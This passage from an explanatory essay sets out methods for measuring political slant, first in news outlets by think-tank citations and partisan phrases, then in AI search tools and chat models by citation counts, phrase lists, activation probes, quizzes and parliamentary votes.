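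In *The problems with the Groseclose/Milyo study of media bias* (2005), the political scientist Brendan Nyhan describes one way the difference could produce a false result. He separates stories about a debate, in which reporters quote both sides, from stories in which they consult an expert about a trend and see no need to quote an opponent. If more of the recognised experts work at liberal or centrist organisations, the expert stories will skew the count. Suppose an outlet cites L and R 45 times each in debate stories, but cites L 20 times and R 10 times in expert stories because L employs twice as many specialists. The totals are 65 and 55, and with k = 0.0231 the outlet scores about 57, seven points left of centre, even if its reporters have no political preference.

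Groseclose and Milyo reply that this requires both that reporters care more about quality than legislators do and that the liberal groups be better. If only one condition holds, the error makes the media look too conservative. They also added rough measures of quality to the model: whether a group is closed to public membership, whether it calls its staff fellows or researchers, and whether its office is somewhere other than K Street, the Washington street famous for lobbyists. These additions changed the average outlet's score by less than three points.

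They are right that the direction of the error is uncertain in principle, but that uncertainty calls for wider margins around the scores than the standard errors in the table, which account only for chance. Nyhan also found the quality measures weak, because conservative think tanks had deliberately copied the titles and structure of the older centrist ones. The measures put the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, in the same class as the RAND Corporation. Nyhan suggested in 2005 that staff with doctorates would be a better measure. When Groseclose later pointed to the doctorates at two conservative institutions, Nyhan answered that degrees don't show whether someone has the policy knowledge that reporters need, and the two never agreed on a test of expertise.

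Lobbying effort is another possible cause. Heritage works hard to get its material to legislators, and if it succeeds, Congress will cite it more than the press does. In *Left Turn* (2011), Groseclose answers that the scores agree with those from a different method, which compares newspapers' phrases with those of the two parties. According to Nyhan, that evidence comes from only a handful of outlets. The correlation across the six outlets that both methods cover is 0.36. It rises to 0.94 without the Wall Street Journal, as Groseclose notes, but it falls to −0.90 if the Washington Times is dropped instead. Six outlets are too few to show whether the methods agree.

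### Advocacy groups and uncounted opponents

Mixing campaign groups with think tanks causes another problem. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that Nyhan quotes, gave the example of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation and the third most cited group in the media sample. A story about racism may quote the NAACP alone, because no respectable group argues in favour of racism. But the NRA is often quoted alongside a gun control group that is also on the list, so the two citations offset each other.

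The measure does not count quotations from politicians. If an article quotes a senator in favour of a bill and a think tank against it, only the think tank goes into the data. Nyhan points out that the New York Times and several other newspapers were in the sample mainly for the months after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when the news was full of Bush administration officials. A reporter who balanced an official's defence of the treatment of prisoners with a quotation from Amnesty International would have added one liberal citation and no conservative one.

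This could produce an incumbency effect in the measure. Officials of the party in power make their own case, and the measure doesn't count them, while some of the opposing case comes from outside groups, which it does count. An outlet that balanced the two sides in the same way throughout would look liberal under a Republican president and conservative under a Democratic one. Counting officials as well would reduce the problem but give the coders more work.

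Individual groups can also get odd scores. Members of Congress who cited the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had an average score of 49.8, which would make it a centrist body. This is because the ACLU opposed a campaign finance bill, and Mitch McConnell, a leading Republican opponent of the bill, made more than an eighth of all citations of the ACLU in Congress. When Groseclose and Milyo reran their model without the ACLU, the average outlet's score rose only from 62.6 to 62.8. They also argued that a list with too many conservative groups does no harm, because it affects the counts for Congress and the media alike. They compared this to a sample with too many tall people, which still gives the right relationship between height and arm length.

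That argument holds if the model describes everyone's choices correctly, but the scores depended heavily on one group. The political scientist John Gasper removed the National Taxpayers Union, which members of Congress cited 566 times and the media only 63 times. Outlets' scores then fell by nearly nine points on average, Good Authority reports. That drop would move NewsHour from 55.8 to about 47, on the other side of the centre, though the New York Times would still be well to the left.

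### Whether the estimates hold over time

Groseclose and Milyo estimate one a and one b for each group over the whole period, so they assume that the group's appeal to liberals and conservatives stayed the same. But they observed some outlets for over a decade and others for a few months. Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal, complained that the newspaper's score came from only four months of 2002, when different institutions might have been in the news than at other times. In the two-group example, if k was 0.0462 in those months but averaged 0.0231 over the decade, an outlet that belonged at 65 would receive a score of 80.

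Adjusted ADA scores correct for changes in how ADA rates members, but not for changes in whom members of a given ideology cite.

Gasper (2011), in *Shifting Ideologies?*, tested the assumption by running the same data through the model in overlapping four-year periods. The estimates were not stable. Every outlet looked more moderate or more conservative in the later periods than in the early and mid-1990s. In the passage that Good Authority quotes, Gasper describes liberal outlets in the early 1990s and conservative ones by the start of the next decade.

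Several changes could explain Gasper's finding. The outlets may have moved, members of Congress may have begun citing different groups, or the news may have turned to subjects on which other groups had more to say. Balancing Bush officials with liberal critics should have made outlets look more liberal after 2001, so if it had any effect, something else outweighed it. Whatever the cause, a single score for the whole period hides a lot of movement, and it is unsafe to compare an outlet from 1992 with one from 2002.

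In *Left Turn*, Groseclose challenged critics to correct the supposed faults, rerun the statistics and publish the result. Gasper's article did much of that in the same year, although Nyhan objects that any rerun still depends on the basic assumption that reporters and politicians cite sources in the same way. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn* likewise calls inferences from shared references more "fragile" than direct measures of bias in communication. The ranking of outlets is probably the safest part of the original study. Groseclose's further claim, that John McCain would have won the 2008 presidential election by 56% to 42% without media bias, requires the distances on the scale to be right as well as the order.

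### The middle of Congress is not neutrality

Even a stable estimate would only locate an outlet relative to American politicians. Groseclose and Milyo say that bias, as they use the term, has nothing to do with accuracy or honesty, and that readers who dislike the word "bias" can substitute "slant". They also concede that Lieberman, who was left of centre in the Senate, might be a centrist or even a conservative by world standards, in which case nearly all 20 outlets would be on the right.

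Their example about trade shows the limitation. Suppose most of the facts favour free trade, but liberals and moderates in Congress are convinced that it is harmful and mostly talk about its problems. By their definition, an unbiased reporter would have to give more facts against free trade than for it. They accept that a representative selection of the facts may be the better ideal for a journalist, but think it is nearly impossible to measure because nobody can list all the facts relevant to a story.

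Nyhan replies that the centre "has no monopoly on truth" and that the press should be independent of it. That seems right as advice to journalists, but the score is still informative about how closely an outlet's sources resemble those of a typical legislator, provided the reader knows which Congress it refers to.

### Citations by AI search tools

An AI search tool combines a language model with a web search and prints links to its sources, so its citations are easy to count. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, collected 366,087 links from answers to real users between March and May 2025 by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. About 9% of the links led to news outlets. Yang rated the outlets by their audience, using a panel of Twitter users matched to voter registration records. A rating of −1 means that mainly Democrats shared the outlet's links,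 and +1 means that mainly Republicans did. Yang classified an outlet as leaning if its rating was beyond 0.33 in either direction.

| Developer | Left-leaning share of news citations | Right-leaning share of news citations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets in the centre band, which is wide enough to include CNN and the New York Times. The band's limits matter because a few outlets receive a large share of the citations. Reuters alone made up 22.8% of the news citations by OpenAI's models. If Reuters' audience changed enough to move its score past −0.33, the band's left edge, OpenAI's left-leaning share would rise from 14.5% to about 37% even if the models' answers stayed the same.

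Yang's search engine may have returned mostly left-leaning pages, so the data can't show how much of the slant came from the model. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, removed that uncertainty by controlling the search results. Six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. For each question, every model received the same ten articles: three from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre, three from the right, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar took the first three articles cited in each answer, subtracted the number from left-leaning publishers from the number from right-leaning ones, and divided by the number cited. All six models leaned left, with scores from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. With three citations, −0.36 means roughly one more left-leaning than right-leaning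 article per answer.

This is better evidence of a preference than Yang's, though it covers only five questions. Hagar also had to search separately for some of the right-leaning articles because real AI tools had cited too few, and the articles found this way may have suited the questions less well. Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, attribute the political bias in AI citations more to the outlet than to the article's content.

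The old argument about expertise applies here too. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that GPT models with web search tended to cite left-leaning sources that were also rated highly for credibility. Selecting sources only for reliability could therefore produce the same list as favoring liberal ones. The fact-checking site PolitiFact was the most common source, so it had a large influence on the result, much as the National Taxpayers Union did in Congress.

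Raters also disagree about what a source represents. Al Jazeera appears in Yang's data as a left-leaning, high-quality outlet. FDD (2026), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, classifies it as state-aligned propaganda. The foundation found sources of this kind in 57% of answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about three international conflicts.

### What does not carry over to AI models

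The choice model would work for AI. A tester could count which think tanks a model cites on policy questions and find the legislator with the closest pattern, although the studies above all start from existing ratings of outlets. Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between think tanks. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site, describes an AEI study in which five chatbots rated 26 think tanks and scored the left-of-centre ones higher. But AEI was studying its own field, and a chatbot's rating of an institution's quality may not match how often it cites that institution.

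Unlike a reporter, who can call any think tank, a model can cite only the pages it can reach. *Revealed*, an analysis by the British think tank IPPR, found that the BBC was missing from ChatGPT's and Gemini's answers to news queries. IPPR notes that AI companies pay for some outlets' content and exclude sources that block access. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that an AI service with open web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, in 287 answers. Such gaps can change the measured lean of a tool's sources without reflecting the model's politics.

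Newspapers also print the same story for every reader, whereas AI tools may store notes about a user and consult them later. Hagar found that a one-sentence note was enough to change the sources a tool cited. A note that the user was a Republican moved the balance 0.125 to the right. The equivalent note for a Democrat moved it only 0.035 to the left, which could have been chance. A note that the user liked a particular publisher raised that publisher's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. Anyone reporting a citation score for an AI tool therefore has to state what information the tool had about the user.

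Groseclose and Milyo's coders read each passage and discarded hostile citations. Automatic counts of links usually skip this step, so they treat an answer that links to an article to debunk it the same as one that relies on it. In Hagar's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading article in 24% of its answers, but this rose to 54% when a note said that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the election's integrity. Hagar cautions that these citations are not necessarily endorsements.

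A frozen model's citations can still change because publishers post new articles, sign or cancel licences and change who may access their sites, and because elections change which officials and critics are in the news. To compare two years, a tester has to store the search results along with the model, as Hagar did with the text of all 50 articles. The tester can then check whether a new model cites different sources from an old one, but each year the stored results become a poorer guide to what users of the live tool are reading.

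## Measuring slant by the words an outlet uses

The two American parties often use different words for the same thing, so word choice can indicate slant even in the many news stories and chatbot replies that cite nobody. In 2005, Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times when discussing the federal tax on the assets of people who have died. Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, used differences like this to place newspapers on a political scale. In 2005, the Washington Post printed "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", while the more conservative Washington Times printed it only 1.3 times as often.

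### From phrases to a score

Gentzkow and Shapiro used a program to pick partisan phrases from the 2005 Congressional Record, so they didn't have to judge for themselves which words were partisan. The program removes very common words and reduces the rest to their roots, so that "war on terror" and "wars on terror" count as one phrase. For each phrase of two or three words, it then calculates

χ² = (R × D′ − D × R′)² ÷ [(R + D)(R + R′)(D + D′)(R′ + D′)]

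R and D are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and R′ and D′ are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The result is high when the parties use a phrase often and at very different rates. Suppose each party utters 100,000 phrases. A phrase that Republicans use 365 times and Democrats use 35 times scores about 270 times higher than one that Republicans use once and Democrats never use, although the second phrase is more one-sided.

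Gentzkow and Shapiro first dropped phrases that newspapers rarely print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", which the majority party uses more often. They then kept the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length.

The next step relates each phrase to members' politics. The measure of a member's politics, y, is George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the member's district or state in 2004. For each phrase p, a straight line describes how its share of a member's listed phrases changes with y:

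share of phrase p = aₚ + bₚ × y

A positive b means that members from more Republican places use the phrase more. The newspaper's score is then the value of y that best fits its own use of all 1,000 phrases:

ŷ = Σ bₚ(fₚ − aₚ) ÷ Σ bₚ²

where fₚ is the phrase's share in the newspaper. For example, suppose the list has only two phrases that matter. As y goes from 0 to 1, "death tax" rises from 0% to 2% of a member's listed phrases and "estate tax" falls from 2% to 0%. If the shares in a newspaper are 0.8% and 1.2%, the formula gives 0.00032 ÷ 0.0008 = 0.4. The newspaper writes like a member whose constituents gave Bush 40% of their votes.

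### Readers, owners and incumbents

The sample was 433 daily newspapers, which together accounted for 74% of American daily circulation. Gentzkow and Shapiro left out Associated Press stories and, as far as they could, opinion articles. When they checked seven of the phrases, about 71% of the uses were in the newspapers' own news stories, but 51% of the uses of "death tax" were in opinion pieces.

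The scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to members of Congress, the estimates had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual values of y. Squaring this gives 37%, so if newspapers are like politicians, about 63% of the variation in their scores is noise. The newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' own ratings of them. The Chicago Defender, an African American newspaper, scored so far from the rest that Gentzkow and Shapiro excluded it. Much of its score came from the phrase "African American", which is a strong sign of a liberal speaker in Congress but in the Defender mostly reflects the newspaper's intended readers.

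Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant between newspapers in the same state, and owners' politics only 4%, which could have been chance. They also estimated that a typical newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from the slant its readers preferred. Consistent with this, Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022), in *Media Slant is Contagious*, found that local newspapers' language moved right where more people watched Fox News, most likely because the channel had changed readers' politics.

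Gentzkow and Shapiro found no sign that newspapers favoured incumbents. After controlling for readers' politics, newspapers in states with a Republican governor used language that was 0.9 percentage points less Republican, a difference that could be due to chance. But the test compares places within one year, under one president, so it can't show whether the whole press changes its language when the presidency changes hands.

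The index has no neutral point, so the average newspaper's score of 0.473 is not evidence of a small liberal bias. Gentzkow and Shapiro say the index compares newspapers with one another, not with unbiased reporting. The closest thing to a reference point in their study is the slant that would earn the average newspaper the most money, which they put at 0.460. That slant depends on what readers want and not directly on who holds office.

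### Why rare phrases mislead

Comparing two groups by their words can make them look more different than they are, because rare phrases can look partisan by chance. Suppose Republicans and Democrats talk equally often and have identical speech habits. A phrase used only once still looks completely partisan, because only one party used it. If a phrase is used twice, both uses come from the same party half the time. The chance that all n uses come from the same party is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is 1 in 8 for four uses and about 1 in 500 for ten.

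If two parties used the same language and every phrase came up exactly twice, about half the phrases would still seem to belong to one party, and the rest would be evenly shared. An analyst who took these counts at face value would expect to identify a speaker's party from one phrase 75% of the time, when the true rate is 50%, the same as chance.

The Congressional Record is full of rare phrases. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, studied 508,352 two-word phrases from speeches between 1873 and 2016. In every session, 99% of them came up fewer than 200 times. They defined partisanship as the probability that a listener who starts with no idea of the speaker's party would, on average, assign to the right party after hearing one phrase:

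π = ½ Σ qⱼᴿ ρⱼ + ½ Σ qⱼᴰ (1 − ρⱼ), where ρⱼ = qⱼᴿ ÷ (qⱼᴿ + qⱼᴰ)

Here qⱼᴿ and qⱼᴰ are the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase j, and ρⱼ is the listener's resulting belief that the speaker is a Republican. If "death tax" and "estate tax" were the only two phrases in the language, the 2005 counts would give π = 0.77.

To see how large the error was, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned speakers to parties at random and repeated the calculation, which should have given 0.5 in every session. The standard estimate was far higher, and it rose and fell with the estimate from the real data, so most of the apparent history of partisan language was an artefact. Even discarding the rarest 99% of phrases didn't remove the error.

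They corrected it in two ways. The first judged each speaker's phrases using only what everyone else had said. In the example where every phrase comes up twice, the other use is equally likely to come from either party, so the listener is right half the time, as they should be. The second added a penalty for every difference between the parties, so a phrase counts as shared unless there is good evidence that it isn't. This version can also adjust for a speaker's state, sex and chamber, and for whether the speaker's party has the majority. When speakers were assigned to parties at random, both methods gave answers close to 0.5.

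In the corrected figures, a listener who heard a one-minute speech would have put a probability of 54% on the speaker's actual party in 1873–75 and 57% in 1989–90. By 2007–09 this had jumped to 73%. Most of the increase came from how the parties talked about the same topics, rather than from talking about different ones. The increase began around the 1994 election, when Republicans won the House with a platform whose wording they had tested on focus groups. Gentzkow and colleagues think this kind of innovation in persuasion is a likely cause, but they don't claim to have proved it.

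The gap between the parties' votes in Congress, by contrast, was already growing in the 1950s. Members who vote more conservatively use more conservative language, with a correlation of 0.54, but within each party the correlation is only 0.13. A score based on words is therefore good at separating the parties but poor at separating moderates from radicals. Hofmarcher, Vavra and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, repeated the analysis with a different language model that finds positions without using party labels. In the 2022 version of their paper, the gap between the parties' language followed the gap in their votes more closely, with an average correlation of 0.77, so the difference between the trends in language and voting may depend partly on the method.

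### How a phrase list ages

Some phrases shift from one party to the other. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that in 1987–88 Republicans said "minimum wage" 37 times per 100,000 phrases and Democrats 19 times. By 2005 it was on the Democratic list. "Tax relief" also switched between the parties before it became firmly Republican. Other phrases are partisan only while Congress is arguing about the subject. The Republican list for 2005 includes "oil for food scandal" and the name of a judge, Priscilla Owen, and neither would help measure the slant of a text written today.

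Other phrases depend on who is in power. On the 2005 list, "President budget" and "Republican leader" are Democratic phrases and "minority leader" is a Republican one, because Republicans then held the White House and both chambers of Congress. When a Democrat is president, Republicans complain about the president's budget instead, and their complaints would be classified as Democratic under the 2005 list.

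"American people" may be a subtler case. Gentzkow and colleagues listed each party's ten most partisan phrases for eight sessions of Congress, and this one appears in four: 1927–28, 1987–88, 2007–08 and 2015–16. Each time, the party that did not hold the presidency used it more. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, and three of them were under Republican presidents, but an opposition party has an obvious reason to speak for the people against the White House.

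The influence of office on language is easier to see in Austria, because parties there govern in coalitions. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) describes a model that predicts a speaker's party from the text of a speech. Coalition partners' language became more alike, and opposition parties' language moved away from the government's. A phrase list drawn up after a change of government would therefore partly measure who is in office.

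A tester can keep one list of partisan phrases permanently or draw up a new one for each Congress. A fixed list always gives the same stored replies the same score, but it becomes less informative every year. *Read My Lips* (2018) found that programs trained to recognise a politician's party in one session of Congress generally did worse on sessions further away. A renewed list keeps up with the language, but it ties the score to the current parties, so the same replies can score differently after an election. If all Republicans started saying "estate tax", a model that had always used the term would score further right.

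Most researchers match the list to the period of the text. Widmer and colleagues compared newspapers from 2005–2008 with speeches from the same years. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) used a new list from the 2021 Congressional Record to score comments on the website Reddit. This is sensible for a single period, but a comparison of two periods needs both lists. In this invented example, negative scores are closer to the Democrats:

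| Text | Old list | New list |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's stored replies | −4 | −1 |
| New model's replies | not scored | −3 |

On the new list, the old model scores −1 and the new model scores −3, so the new model is two points further left. A tester who scored each model only on the list of its own time would report −4 and then −3, a small move to the right, because the change of list alone raises the old model's score by 3 points.

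### Comparing AI text with speeches in Congress

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied the method to 20 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced. The list had 1,000 two-word phrases for each party, from speeches between 2010 and 2022. Rozado asked each model for policy recommendations on 27 topics and for comments on 290 public figures, then calculated

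score = distance from Democrats' usage − distance from Republicans' usage

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the listed phrases in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. All 20 models had negative scores, so their language was closer to the Democrats'. Base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots, leaned the same way but much less. As a check, Rozado scored a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated at 0.80 with the outlets' ratings by AllSides, a company that rates media bias.

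The check supports the ranking of texts from left to right, but it doesn't show that a score of zero means no slant. Rozado also tested a model deliberately trained to be right-wing, and it used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. One explanation Rozado offers is that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" are more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "fiscal year". If so, ordinary text without any slant would score below zero.

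The prompts may also have affected the results. "Voting rights" was one of the topics and is also on the Democratic list, so a model could hardly answer without using a Democratic phrase. A better reference point might be what people whose politics are known write in response to the same prompts.

Rozado's list covers twelve years and three presidents. Pooling the years probably makes the list less sensitive to which party holds the presidency, because a phrase used more by one party in the first half and by the other in the second tends to cancel out. But pooling also hides any change in the parties' language during that time.

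### Political directions inside a model

Researchers can also look for slant in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small open models for a statement by each of 552 named politicians, nearly all members of the 2019–21 Congress. They recorded the activations of the models' attention heads, components that combine information from different parts of the text. For each head, they fitted a probe, a weighted sum of its activations that predicts the politician's DW-NOMINATE score.

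They tested the probes on politicians whose scores they had held back. The best probe in each model ranked these politicians well, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.86, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the scores. The same probes also worked when the models wrote in the style of 400 news outlets, where the correlations with published ratings of the outlets were 0.72 to 0.80. This suggests that the probes had found something more general than the politicians' scores, which are public and which the models could have memorised.

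Kim and colleagues then changed the activations while the models were writing:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × θ

where θ is the direction that the probe had found, σ is the usual variation in the activations and α sets the strength and side of the push. Positive values made essays more conservative and negative values more liberal. The correlation between α and the essays' slant was 0.61 for Llama 2 but only about 0.4 for the other two models.

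Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for a partisan direction in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When Tam asked the model for the party behind each tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. A probe of its activations ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one about 94% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many tweets have no political content, but the model's activations seem to contain more information about party than its answers do.

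Tam also removed this direction while the model was writing, but some of the text was still slanted. The model described Bernie Sanders blandly as a senator from Vermont, but it completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and it kept a left-leaning view of repealing Obamacare. A probe reading of zero therefore does not guarantee neutral text, as it should if slant were a position on one line. Pushing the model along the direction also made it invent quotations from real politicians.

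*The Neutral Mask* (2026) uses the same direction to compare the base model with the chat version, and argues that the training behind the chat version left the partisan structure intact. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues argue that a single left–right line can mix up separate concepts, so they measure several dimensions instead.

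A stored probe gives the same reading for a frozen model after any election, but that reading still depends on the politicians whose scores or tweets were used to train the probe. Updating a probe is harder than updating a phrase list, because Kim and colleagues' method needs a model whose training data covers the members of the new Congress, and a frozen model's data won't cover the newcomers. Nourji (2026) has extended the approach to the European Parliament, where a single left–right line may fit less well.

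### Words compared with citations

Counting phrases takes much less work than counting citations, because nobody has to read each passage. It also draws on much more text. The average newspaper in Gentzkow and Shapiro's sample used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times in a year. Counting phrases is also more practical for a chatbot that answers without naming sources.

However, the program ignores context, so it counts "the so-called death tax" as ordinary Republican language. It also misses one-sided arguments that avoid partisan phrases. A model could argue only for abolishing the tax while calling it "the tax on inheritances" throughout, and a developer could improve a model's score by changing its vocabulary without changing what it argues. Counting citations would catch some of this if the model relied on one side's think tanks, but it would miss the tone in which the model discusses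 them.

Rating television channels by their guests and by their language can give opposite results. An earlier study rated cable channels by their guests' campaign donations and found that Fox News, CNN and MSNBC all moved right after the 2016 election. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) instead used GPT-4o to score the language in transcripts from 0 (liberal) to 100 (conservative). Between 2013–2016 and 2017–2020, MSNBC moved left from 46.1 to 34.3 and CNN from 50.2 to 42.0, while Fox News moved right from 68.6 to 74.9. Both results could be correct, because if a channel invites more people from a new Republican government and then criticises them, its guest rating will move right while its language rating moves left. Using an AI grader avoids the need for a phrase list, but what counts as neutral, a score of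 50, then depends on what the grader learned in training.

Citation scores and phrase scores depend on Congress in different ways. Groseclose and Milyo needed a political centre to call an outlet biased. Gentzkow and Shapiro did not need one, but their list of phrases came from a single year of speeches. Phrases are probably less stable than citations, because a party can change its vocabulary much faster than a think tank can change its reputation. Gentzkow and Shapiro quote a Republican staff member who said the party had to train its members to say "death tax".

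## Comparing models with voters, parties and parliaments

Testers can also ask a model directly for its opinions. Pollsters, quiz writers and parliaments put the same questions to many people or parties, so there are plenty of human answers to compare with a model's.

### Quizzes and opinion surveys

Many early tests used the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI still gives it to chatbots every day. The prompt tells the chatbot to choose one of four answers, from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree". If the chatbot refuses ten times, the site scores the chatbot's most recent answer from an earlier day.

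*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models' forced answers to the Political Compass Test are unstable. The answers changed with the wording of the instruction that forced a choice, and also when models were free not to pick an option or could reply at length. A score from the test therefore partly reflects the tester's prompt.

The quiz's zero depends on which statements it includes. Suppose a quiz has ten statements, each worth one point to the left or the right, and a voter's answers split five to five. If a statement the voter answered on the right is replaced with one that the voter, like nearly everyone, answers on the left, the voter moves from zero to two points left. Lott points out that the questions have stayed the same for decades, which makes it easy to compare results over time. Elections don't move this zero, but that stability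 isn't evidence that the zero is neutral.

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used the public as the reference point instead. Their test, OpinionQA, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys and compared models' answers with those of American adults and of 60 demographic groups. For each question,

agreement = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

where N is the number of options and W is the average number of steps along the options that it takes to turn one set of answers into the other. If the public splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, and a model that gives it 60% of the time scores 1. The models of the time differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change.

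After an election, the average voter often moves in the opposite direction to Congress, as the thermostat model predicts. Some survey questions also change meaning. After an inauguration, a question about whether the president is doing a good job refers to a different person, and a frozen model may still answer it about the previous president.

Researchers have since turned to larger sets of questions and to tasks closer to what users ask for. IssueBench (2025), also by Röttger and colleagues, has about 2.49 million requests for writing help on 212 issues. A grader decides whether each response is for, against or neutral on its issue.

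### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) adapted this method to China and the United States. It combined 100 IssueBench templates, such as a request for a letter to one's boss about an issue, with 30 issues about each country. With three framings of each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 prompts for each of four models. Newer models have since replaced all four. An AI grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated each response on a five-step scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical.

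The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from their results.

| Model (developer's country) | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
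| Qwen-3 (China) | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models wrote more favourably about China's issues when prompted in Chinese. On American issues, prompting in Chinese made the American models more favourable and the Chinese models more critical. Across all 60 issues, the language of the prompt made slightly more difference than the developer's country. Even so, neutral texts were the largest group for every model in both languages, at 43% to 67%.

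Elections affect this test, like other tests of equal treatment, mainly through its list of issues. The list includes the US plan to annex Greenland, which was in the news because of who was president, and Lim and Röttger say the list needs regular updating.

They also took the issues about China from American news and the issues about the United States from Chinese news. Each country's press complains about the other, so the China list includes cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs. It isn't obvious that a text on those subjects should be balanced, so a score of −20 on such a list doesn't prove bias against China. The differences between languages and between models are better evidence of bias, because every model wrote about the same issues.

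### Votes on parliamentary motions

Parliaments have voted on far more questions than any quiz contains. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands (2022–2024), 10,584 from Norway (2018–2024) and 2,480 from Spain (2016–2025), along with the votes of 15, 9 and 10 parties respectively. They kept only the clauses that propose an action, because the preambles often argue for the motion. They told each model to answer only "for" or "against", with abstention as a third option for the Spanish motions.

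Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, six small open models, one model built for Norwegian and one built for Spanish. All are far behind current models. In the Netherlands, the models agreed most with left-wing parties such as the Socialist Party and GroenLinks-PvdA, and least with two far-right parties, the PVV and Forum for Democracy. In Norway, they agreed most with Red, the Socialist Left and the Greens, and least with the Conservatives and the Progress Party. In Spain, they also agreed most with left-wing parties, and agreed very little with the conservative PP and the far-right Vox. When the researchers reworded the instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, the smaller models changed some of their votes, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

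Agreement rates can mislead if a model tends to answer "for". Suppose one party votes for 70 of 100 motions and another votes for 40. A model that always answers "for" agrees with the first party on 70% of motions and with the second on 40%, regardless of their content. Opposition parties often propose motions that the government votes down, so a model that favors "for" can appear to support the opposition. This can't fully explain the Dutch result, because the PVV was also in opposition for most of the period.

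An election can change agreement rates too. A party that joins a coalition may vote against motions it would have supported in opposition, which lowers its agreement rate with a frozen model. The set of parties also changes. During the Dutch period, two parties merged and another, NSC, was founded, so Chen and colleagues assigned NSC its leader's earlier votes.

Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of party positions from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties from 0 to 10 on economics (left to right) and on culture (liberal to traditional). They fitted a regression that predicts a party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Dutch results, the models scored roughly 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on culture. These scores are centrist on a scale with a midpoint of 5, though Chen and colleagues call the models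 centre-left because progressive parties fall in the same economic band. On culture, the progressive parties scored about 1 to 2, far from the models. A regression like this may also place a model near the middle because its votes follow no party's pattern.

Their other experiment avoids most of these problems. They gave the models the same motions again, but each time the prompt named a party as the source:

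entity bias = % of motions supported with the party named − % supported with no party named

If a model supports 60 of 100 motions when no party is named and 52 when the prompt credits them to a certain party, its entity bias towards that party is −8. Most models became less supportive when the prompt named a right-wing party, and the effect was strong for GPT-4o mini in all three countries. Some results had little to do with ideology. Mistral-7B became less supportive of nearly every Norwegian party, and Llama 2 became more supportive of almost every party in Spain.

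The reference point in this experiment is the model's own vote on an identical text, so it doesn't depend on who won the last election. A reader can infer something about the purpose of a vague motion from the party's name, so some change in the vote may be reasonable. But that applies to parties on both sides, so it doesn't explain why the negative effect was concentrated on the right.

### Equal service for large and small parties

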